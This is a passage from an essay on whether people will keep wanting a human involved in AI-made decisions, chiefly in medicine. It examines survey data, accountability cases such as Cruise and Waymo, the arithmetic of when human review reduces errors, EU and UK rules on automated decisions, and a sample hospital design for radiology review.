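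Experiments seem to show the opposite trend. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research, found that people's reluctance to accept AI was small on average and had been decreasing. Both findings could be right, because many consumer experiments involve minor choices, such as which product to buy, while the Swiss respondents were considering illness, jobs and prison. People may be getting used to AI in shops while becoming warier of it in hospitals. Researchers also study different products from year to year, which could explain some of the decrease.

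American polls don't show people warming to AI in medicine either. The share of adults open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), which commissioned the survey. The latest poll included about 1,000 people, so a ten-point fall is unlikely to be chance. Ravi Tripathi, the center's chief health informatics officer, attributes the drop to the usual cycle of hype and disappointment, and expects openness to rise again over the next two to five years. If it keeps falling while AI improves, that would count against his view.

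*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment in their own care, twice as many as were comfortable. Pew also found 60% uncomfortable when it asked a similar question in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. AI's rapid progress between the two surveys seems to have made no difference to that figure.

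Some groups did change their minds about whether AI would be good for patients' health. Among adults under 30, the share expecting it to make health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting it to make health better rose by eight points to 42%. If people were responding only to how well AI performs, one would expect both groups to move in the same direction.

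Only 5% of respondents were open to AI deciding health insurance claims by itself, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. For translation, by contrast, 26% would accept AI alone and another 52% would accept it if a human did the final review. Few people look to an insurer's claims department for comfort, so a desire for human warmth can't explain much of the resistance to AI there. People may worry that the insurer will use AI to save money at their expense. If so, a more accurate model would not reassure them unless they also trusted the insurer's aims.

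### Using AI more without trusting it more

More Americans now use AI chatbots, including for their health. In 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot. By June 2026, 51% said they used them (Pew Research Center, 2026). The real increase may be larger, because the earlier figure included people who had tried a chatbot once and stopped. A quarter of adults use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, according to Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

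Yet trust in AI for health information is low, even among people who use it. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, a third trusted it and a third distrusted it. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

Most of these people used AI alongside their doctors. Of the recent users, 59% had used AI to research a problem before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump and then books an appointment can value the chatbot and still want the doctor to be accountable for the diagnosis.

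Others used AI because they had no good alternative. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, 16% because they could not get to see a provider, and 21% because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. In households earning under $24,000, 32% gave cost as a reason, compared with 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. KFF (2026), a health research organization, also found that many people, particularly younger ones, used AI because of cost or difficulty getting care. But poorer Americans are the least keen on AI in healthcare. Yam and colleagues found that 25% of lower-income adults expected it to improve patients' health, compared with 55% of upper-income adults. So some people who use AI in place of a doctor are probably among those who most want a doctor.

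Someone could also use AI every day and still object to a hospital using it on her without asking. She chooses to open ChatGPT and can ignore its answer, but she may not know that her hospital uses AI at all. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 46% were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over it.

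People who use AI more see more of its mistakes. About one in ten recent users in the Gallup survey had received advice they believed was unsafe.

Two of the more alarming figures are probably too high. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center states that 51% of adults surveyed had made an important health decision with AI without consulting a professional. But only 25% of adults in the Gallup survey had used AI for health information at all, so the 51% may cover only AI users. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of information from AI and projected this to 14 million adults, but 14% of a quarter of American adults is only about 9 million.

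Rising use of AI is therefore weak evidence that people no longer want an accountable human. It would be stronger evidence if people who had good, affordable doctors chose AI instead for important decisions.

### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

Some people say no evidence would change their minds about AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examined attitudes to AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. Psychologists treat this as a sign of moral conviction.

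The conviction also seems to predict what people do. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary by the researchers, who report that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, up to 573 days later. This makes it less likely that opponents were just claiming a conviction they didn't hold when they took the survey. But the conviction may not be why they used AI less, since people with little use for a technology may also find it easier to condemn.

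One underlying attitude best explained people's views of all four uses of AI. The study concludes that opponents react morally first and find practical arguments afterwards. That may be right, but a general distrust of technology companies could also explain the result, since it would lower people's opinion of everything those companies sell. None of the four uses was medical, so the study can't show how many patients would refuse a better AI doctor on principle.

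People are also poor judges of what they will think later. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans believed test-tube babies were against God's will. By 1978, the year the first one was born, more than half said they would use IVF if they were married and could not otherwise have a child. But opposition to genetically modified food has lasted for decades in much of Europe despite reassuring evidence about its safety. IVF visibly helped couples, while shoppers noticed little benefit from modified corn. If that difference matters, AI in medicine may gain acceptance as IVF did, at least among patients it visibly helps.

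It is more informative to ask how much better AI would have to be before people accepted it. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) have registered an experiment with about 1,500 US adults to find the smallest improvement at which each person would accept AI, with and without human oversight. It includes a task with real money, which gives participants some reason to answer truthfully. Their examples include autonomous weapons and AI judges, but the method would also suit diagnosis well. It could distinguish patients who would switch to AI for 5% fewer errors from those who would refuse even for 90% fewer, and whose objection is therefore different.

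Accountability seems to affect these moral judgments. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that five perceived qualities predicted most of the variation in how acceptable Americans considered different uses of AI: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. A company might therefore make its AI more acceptable by making somebody accountable for it, without improving the model.

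### The argument that a doctor must always answer

Parsons and Rodman make the best case for a permanent human role in their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News quotes at length. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment differs because it requires deciding which risks a particular patient should accept.

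Suppose a woman of 84 has an irregular heartbeat. A blood thinner would lower her risk of stroke but raise her risk of serious bleeding. She lives alone, falls often and watched her sister live for years after a stroke. No trial can determine how much she should fear each outcome, and few trials enroll people like her. Her doctor may have good reasons to depart from the guidelines, and Parsons and Rodman write that "someone must answer for that deviation". They add that a doctor who expects to see her again will also think about how to keep her trust if the treatment goes wrong.

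Part of this argument depends on what AI can do. Software could ask the woman about her falls and her sister, perhaps more patiently than a doctor with ten minutes. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who wrote an essay in *JAMA* with the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, think it already can. They cite a study of 461 real patient visits in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. In the study, an AI gathered information by chat and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of physicians who had seen the patient and had access to the AI's advice. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that keeping physicians in the loop will do more harm than good.

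The claim about ownership does not depend on skill, so better AI can't refute it. But Parsons and Rodman argue that a doctor owns a decision only if she has thought it through herself and has something to lose if it goes badly, which a doctor who signs whatever appears on the screen has not done. Accountability may therefore reduce accuracy, because a doctor who reasons about each decision will sometimes replace a good plan with a worse one. Many patients might accept a small loss of accuracy in return for a doctor who knows them, but few would if the doctor's involvement doubled their risk of death.

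The medical profession has mostly sided with Parsons and Rodman. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Today most people would probably say no. But his question is largely about competence, so their answers could change if AI emergency care had a long record of saving more lives than doctors.

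Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, agrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler that AI will often make better decisions, but he expects patients to keep valuing other things that doctors do. Interviews in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* suggest what these might be. One patient always wanted to have "a doctor in front of you who explains things to you". Another said that people with cancer need someone to hold their hand. Neither patient was talking about accuracy, and a doctor could do both things even if an AI had made the diagnosis.

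### A company in place of a driver

One objection to Parsons and Rodman is that the "someone" who answers need not be a clinician, since organizations already answer for much of medicine. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, the patient complains to the hospital and may never learn which technician made the mistake.

Driverless taxis are a useful test of whether people insist on having a person who answers for harm. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. A passenger who gets hurt has no driver to blame, but she can complain to Waymo, sue it or ask a regulator to act. Large numbers of people have accepted this arrangement. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also use Waymo as an example, but to argue about deaths. They write that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's cars would.

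Driverless taxis also show how accountability works when a company has to provide it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company's chief executive resigned, and Cruise settled with her. General Motors later stopped funding the taxi business. Few doctors who injure a patient face consequences on that scale.

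Cruise did much worse at explaining what had happened. It later admitted to filing a false report that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. A company can have more reason than an individual to hide what happened, because the truth may threaten the whole business. Cruise had to answer properly only because regulators could obtain the video and stop its cars.

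Having a person in the car does not guarantee a fairer result. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver behind the wheel was watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame, but her case looks a lot like Elish's moral crumple zone.

Still, taxi passengers all want the same simple thing, to arrive quickly and unhurt, and nobody has to decide which risks suit them. The trip ends after twenty minutes, whereas a woman on blood thinners may need advice for years. A crash is also obvious and usually on video, but when a sick patient gets worse, it can be hard to tell whether anyone made a mistake, so a company can more easily deny one.

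Passengers in self-driving cars are also a self-selected group. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organization, about six in ten drivers said they would be afraid to ride in one. Some passengers may never have thought about who would answer for a crash. The comparison with self-driving cars therefore fits prescription renewals and routine eye screening much better than a decision to stop chemotherapy.

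### Which reasons are likely to last

Nobody has asked the same patients over several years, as AI improved, why they wanted a human. Any forecast is therefore a judgment, and the one in the table could be wrong in several places.

| Reason for wanting a human | Likely future |
|---|---|
| Doubts about AI's accuracy | Weakens as AI improves |
| Someone to catch AI's mistakes | Weakens as AI improves |
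| Worry about being an unusual case | Weakens as AI improves, but slowly |
| Compensation for harm | Depends on law |
| Someone to sanction | Depends mostly on law |
| Reasons, and a chance to change the decision | Depends mostly on law |
| Sharing responsibility for a hard choice | Likely to last |
| Comfort and attention from another person | Likely to last |
| A belief that people should do certain jobs | Likely to last for some people |

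Doubts about accuracy should weaken most, provided patients can see evidence they trust. Better performance on written cases probably won't be enough. A hospital that published its AI's error rates by patient age and condition would do more to persuade a skeptical 78-year-old. The wish for someone to catch mistakes should weaken too, as AI makes fewer mistakes and people learn that reviewers often miss them.

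People's worry that AI will overlook what is unusual about them will probably take longer to fade. In experiments, the worry disappeared when researchers described the AI's care as personalized, but people can still think of facts about themselves that a machine might not know. Conversation may ease this worry more than accuracy does, because a patient who has told a chatbot such facts has less reason to think it overlooked them.

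The reasons that depend on law could change quickly, even without progress in AI. A patient who wants a doctor because she can sue one would lose that reason if the law made AI companies pay for harm at least as readily. She might also stop needing a doctor to hear her objections if a company had to provide someone who could reverse its software's decisions. The demand for sanctions would be harder to meet. Regulators can shut a company down, as the Cruise case shows, but some injured people want to see an individual face what happened and won't be satisfied by a fine.

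The wish to share responsibility with a person may last even as AI improves. Some people will surely learn to lean on AI as they lean on doctors, but a family that turns off a ventilator on a program's advice may still feel alone with the decision afterwards, however sound the advice was. The wish for human comfort also seems likely to last for many patients, because they want another person's attention, which a better machine doesn't supply. That is less certain than it looks, since some users already find chatbots supportive and some prefer not to have a person listening.

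The belief that only people should do certain jobs is the hardest to predict. It could fade over a generation, as opposition to IVF did, or become part of people's political identity. Adults under 30 are growing more pessimistic about AI, which is a reason to doubt that the belief will die out with older people.

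## How to design an oversight role that can change decisions

Many people will probably go on wanting a human involved in decisions about them, so hospitals, schools and agencies have to work out what that person should do. If the aim is to reduce errors, three numbers determine whether a reviewer helps. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. If all errors are equally bad, review reduces errors only when

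*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she adds, both as a share of all cases.

### Why reviewing every case gets harder to justify

A reviewer can make decisions less accurate overall even if she rarely overturns a correct output. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 30 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors removes 12. If she also overturns 1% of the 970 correct outputs, she adds about 10 errors, so there are about 2 fewer than if the AI had worked alone. If she overturns 2%, she adds about 19, and there are about 7 more than if the AI had worked alone.

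The better the AI, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can afford. The table assumes that she always corrects 40% of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Highest *f* at which review still breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 3% | 12 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.04% |

In the last row, she reviews 2,500 cases for each error she corrects, which takes more than 200 hours at five minutes a case.

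She would probably also correct a smaller share of the errors, because the ones a very good AI still makes may be hard for anyone to spot, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies that fits this arithmetic. In it, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the people and raised it when the AI was not. An average over so many tasks can't show how a particular reviewer would do, but it is a good reason not to assume she will help.

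But errors are rarely equally bad. The reviewer who removes 12 errors and adds 19 is still worth having if the errors she removes do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as those she adds. Weighting errors by harm can also count against review. The arbitrators in the London breast screening study prevented about 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer they dismissed. That is an excellent result if the two mistakes count equally, but a bad one for a woman who considers a missed cancer more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

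### Sending reviewers the doubtful cases

Reviewing fewer cases can prevent more errors. Suppose the software makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and can pick out 100 cases that contain 20 of them. A reviewer who checks only those 100 has more time for each and knows that one in five is wrong, so she might correct 70% of the errors. If she still overturns 2% of the correct outputs, she removes 14 errors and adds about 2, leaving about 12 fewer than the AI alone would make.

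The MASAI trial and the Texas essay engine both direct human attention in this way. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, conformal prediction. The software produces a set of answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, restricting people to the set made the final decisions more accurate. But the 95% is an average over all cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble those the developers used to calibrate the software. The figure could be much lower for patients with an unusual condition.

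Any such method misses the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. In the example, 10 errors remain among the 900 cases that nobody reviews. So the hospital also needs to check a random sample of those cases, mainly to see whether the number of hidden errors is growing.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. Both depend on whether the reviewer can spot an error and act on it, and on timing. Even a skilled radiologist with full authority can't do much about a wrong output if she first sees it after the patient has gone into surgery.

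Sterz and colleagues list similar conditions: power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and an intention to do the job properly. Self-control includes being able to pay attention, which even a conscientious person may not manage while watching a fleet of self-driving cars for hours. They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for what happens. So a reviewer who lacked them is a moral crumple zone, and the organization can't fairly blame her.

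To be able to change decisions, an overseer needs information, skill, time, authority and freedom from punishment for justified disagreement. An organization can measure each of these, although every measure can mislead.

| Condition | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How often the reviewer opens the full record | She may open it without reading it |
| Skill | Share of planted errors she corrects, and of correct test cases she overturns | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
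| Time | Time per case, compared with how long a careful review takes | A file can stay open while she does something else |
| Authority | Share of her overrides that take effect | She may not bother to override if she expects to lose |
| No penalty for justified disagreement | Pay, ratings and discipline of reviewers who override often and rarely | Some who override often may be doing it badly |

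The last condition matters because a reviewer can be formally allowed to disagree and still be penalized for it, as naviHealth's staff reportedly were if they missed their targets. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalized for overriding an AI, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Managers should still tell a reviewer if she keeps overturning correct outputs, but they should judge each override by what she knew at the time, as jurors are supposed to do in a negligence case.

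### Measuring whether review works

The most common measure is the share of outputs a reviewer overrides, but it is not very informative by itself. Suppose two reviewers each override 20 of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, a rate of 2%. The first corrects 20 of the 30 errors, so 10 remain. The second replaces 20 correct outputs with wrong ones, which raises the number of errors to 50.

The organization therefore needs to know how the cases turned out. Independent experts can check a random sample, as with insurance denials. To estimate *c* and *f*, the experts need both outputs that reviewers accepted and outputs that reviewers overrode.

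Planting errors is a quicker way to check whether a reviewer catches the AI's mistakes. Some airports do this with baggage screening, where software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of bags and reveals them once the screener has responded. A hospital could add old scans with known outcomes and wrong AI outputs to a radiologist's queue, and reveal each test before it affected anyone's care. The tests might also keep her alert by making errors more common. However, they take up working time, and she should know that the hospital uses them.

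A small test can't show whether a reviewer reduces errors. If she corrects 20 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 54%. Wrongful overrides are even harder to measure because they are rare. If she wrongly overrides 10 of 1,000 correct outputs, her true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. In the earlier example, review reduces errors only if that rate is below 1.2%, so even a test this large could not show whether she was helping. A hospital could pool results for the whole department, which would show whether its review process works but not which radiologists are good at it.

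People who review one case at a time can't see some problems, so Gaube and colleagues recommend that others look for patterns across cases. In their example of AI that reads head scans, radiologists correct individual outputs, while senior radiologists and safety staff check every week or month for clusters of overrides, changes in how often the AI raises an alert, and unusual delays. The senior radiologists and safety staff can restrict the AI to certain patients or suspend it. Regulators and compliance officers form a further layer of oversight. In Allegheny County, screeners were making useful overrides while the software was reading parts of families' histories as zero. Someone looking for patterns across cases might have noticed the error years earlier.

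When there are several overseers, each may assume that another will act, so adding more does not guarantee better oversight. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk between two designated overseers when they wrote down who was responsible for what in a worked example about hiring.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organizations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

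These rules cover skill and authority well, but they don't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act recognizes the danger of automation bias. The Act's remedy is to help overseers stay aware of that danger. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness is not enough, since doctors who had trained for 20 hours still followed bad advice. Gaube and colleagues add that the requirements are hard to turn into tests that an organization could pass or fail.

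The duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026 for AI used in education and other areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved that date to December 2, 2027, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus regulation has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now August 2, 2028. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so much diagnostic AI will be in use for years before Article 14 applies to it.

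Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally bans decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026) lists the exceptions, which include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented. The rules are tighter for health data. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

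The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organizations have a reason to add a human who does very little. In December 2023 the EU's highest court made the rule harder to avoid this way, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that predicts how long patients need care might be making automated decisions under the GDPR, even if an insurer's doctor signs the decision letters. No ruling has yet applied the reasoning that way.

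In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of a woman whose phone company had refused her a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This right provides some answerability even if no human made the decision.

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change in early 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the move. The existing article applies unless the EU adopts a new text.

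### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

On February 5, 2026, new rules replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and allowed more automated decisions if organizations provide certain safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system. The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

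The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, be able to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The organization should keep a record of the reviewer's involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data is not enough. A doctor who signs a denial in a second clearly would not meet this standard either. A manager who checks the attendance data before warning an employee for lateness does meet it.

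Organizations may not apply this test strictly to themselves. Most employers told the ICO that their automated recruitment tools only supported human decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was also not final in November 2026, when its *AdTech 3.0* still described the guidance as "forthcoming".

The ICO's draft conflicts to some extent with the case for reviewing only some decisions, because the ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision and does not accept spot checks. If a hospital sends only 100 of 1,000 cases to a reviewer, the other 900 may count as solely automated. For decisions based on health data, the hospital would then need the patient's explicit consent or one of a few other legal grounds. It could avoid this by reviewing every case, though that might produce more errors. The problem is smaller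 where a doctor considers the AI's reading alongside the other evidence before deciding on treatment, because her judgment may count as the human involvement.

### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasized human discretion, and others called for meaningful human input. He argued that most research shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. American judges, for example, have often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing.

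Green's deeper objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, partly because judges could disagree with it. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes sentences, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to influence them.

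The reviewer can then be blamed for the system's mistakes. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the software.

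Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. They would first ask whether some uses are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, how much individual judgment the decision requires, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make routine decisions mostly alone and keep an untrustworthy one out of decisions that need a lot of judgment. In cases between these, people would keep deciding without the algorithm unless tests showed that it improved their decisions. The tests would study people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a lab and then with the staff who would use it.

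The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology this way. After approval, the agency would keep tracking overrides and checking them for racial disparities. Officials who had publicly defended using the system would find it harder to blame a caseworker for it.

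One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught machines' errors. Green mentions the Allegheny study but gives more weight to contrary findings. He also wrote before most of the medical trials of language models, though many of those trials support him.

Institutional review also has weaknesses. A committee can approve a system as carelessly as a doctor can sign a denial, and the officials who want the software would write the case for it. Approval in advance also cannot catch every later fault. In Massachusetts, a teacher found the scoring errors after the state had adopted the system. Small clinics could not afford to run experiments on every product, although groups of hospitals could share the results.

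Green's approach also requires evidence that the algorithm works, without requiring the same of existing human decisions. If those decisions are poor, a long approval process could harm the people it is supposed to protect. But Green is right that anyone who presents a human reviewer as the reason a system is safe should have evidence that the reviewer catches the system's errors.

### Three jobs for one person

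Oversight rules often ask too much of the reviewer by giving her three jobs: catching errors, explaining decisions and hearing appeals, and bearing liability if something goes wrong. These jobs need different abilities, and doing one can make another harder.

Catching errors requires concentration, independent judgment and information the AI may lack, but the reviewer never needs to meet the patient. Explaining a decision requires time with the patient, access to the system's records and the power to reopen the case. Bearing liability requires money, and liability does the most good when the party that pays can also fix the software.

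A doctor who reviews the AI's recommendations, explains mistakes and hears appeals has reasons to do each of these jobs badly. Fear of a lawsuit may make her defer to the AI and keep her from explaining a mistake frankly. If she approved the original decision, she is also a poor judge of an appeal against it.

British law distinguishes human involvement in a decision from a later human review. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, an organization that makes a significant automated decision about someone must explain it in terms of their own case, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and have a person review it. The reviewer needs all the data the system used, any new evidence from the patient, and the authority to change the result. The organization normally has a month to act. The ICO also recommends tracking how often these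 reviews change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

An organization cannot pass its responsibility to the software. The ICO has warned that companies must still protect personal data when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). But the warning does not settle how a hospital and a software company should share the cost of an injury.

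### One way for a hospital to divide the work

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 emergency head scans a month and uses AI to look for bleeding. The AI has proved more accurate than the radiologists on the hospital's own patients, and it can pick out 100 scans that account for most of its errors.

A radiologist reads those 100 scans, first without the AI's output and then with it, like the double reading that mock jurors favored. She also reads 18 of the other 900, chosen at random. An emergency doctor can ask her to read any other scan, for example when a patient seems sicker than the AI's result suggests. At ten minutes a scan, the 118 readings take about 20 hours a month, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000.

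The random sample is too small to measure the AI's usual error rate, and most months it would contain no errors, but it could help reveal a serious failure. If a software update raised the error rate among the 900 scans to 10%, a sample of 18 would include at least one error about 85% of the time. A senior radiologist would follow up any error with a larger check, run the planted tests and have the authority to switch the AI off.

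A physician who is not treating the patient explains results and hears complaints. She has the scan, the AI's log and the patient's record, and she can order a new reading from a radiologist who has not seen the earlier one. The hospital gives every patient her contact details, and its agreement with its insurer allows her to speak frankly. The treating doctor still talks through hard choices with the family and doesn't need to know how the software works to do so.

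If a patient has a valid claim, the hospital pays it, so the patient doesn't have to work out whom to sue. If the software was at fault, the hospital then recovers the money from the AI company. The radiologist answers to her licensing board for careless readings of the scans she saw, but not for scans the hospital decided not to show her. The contract with the AI company must not shift the company's share of the cost to her.

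The hospital should not start this way. It could begin with radiologists reading every scan and reduce their role in stages, as Utah plans to do with prescriptions. It should base each reduction on how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce, rather than on how often they agree with the AI. If the AI can't flag the scans it is likely to get wrong, the hospital has no good reason to move to selective review. Some places may require a physician to sign every report. A small hospital may have to share the senior radiologist and the complaints physician with other hospitals.

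Some patients will want a radiologist to look at their scan even if she is less accurate than the AI. The hospital could let them request a reading, tell them how often radiologists overturn a correct result, and have a second radiologist settle any disagreement between the first radiologist and the AI.
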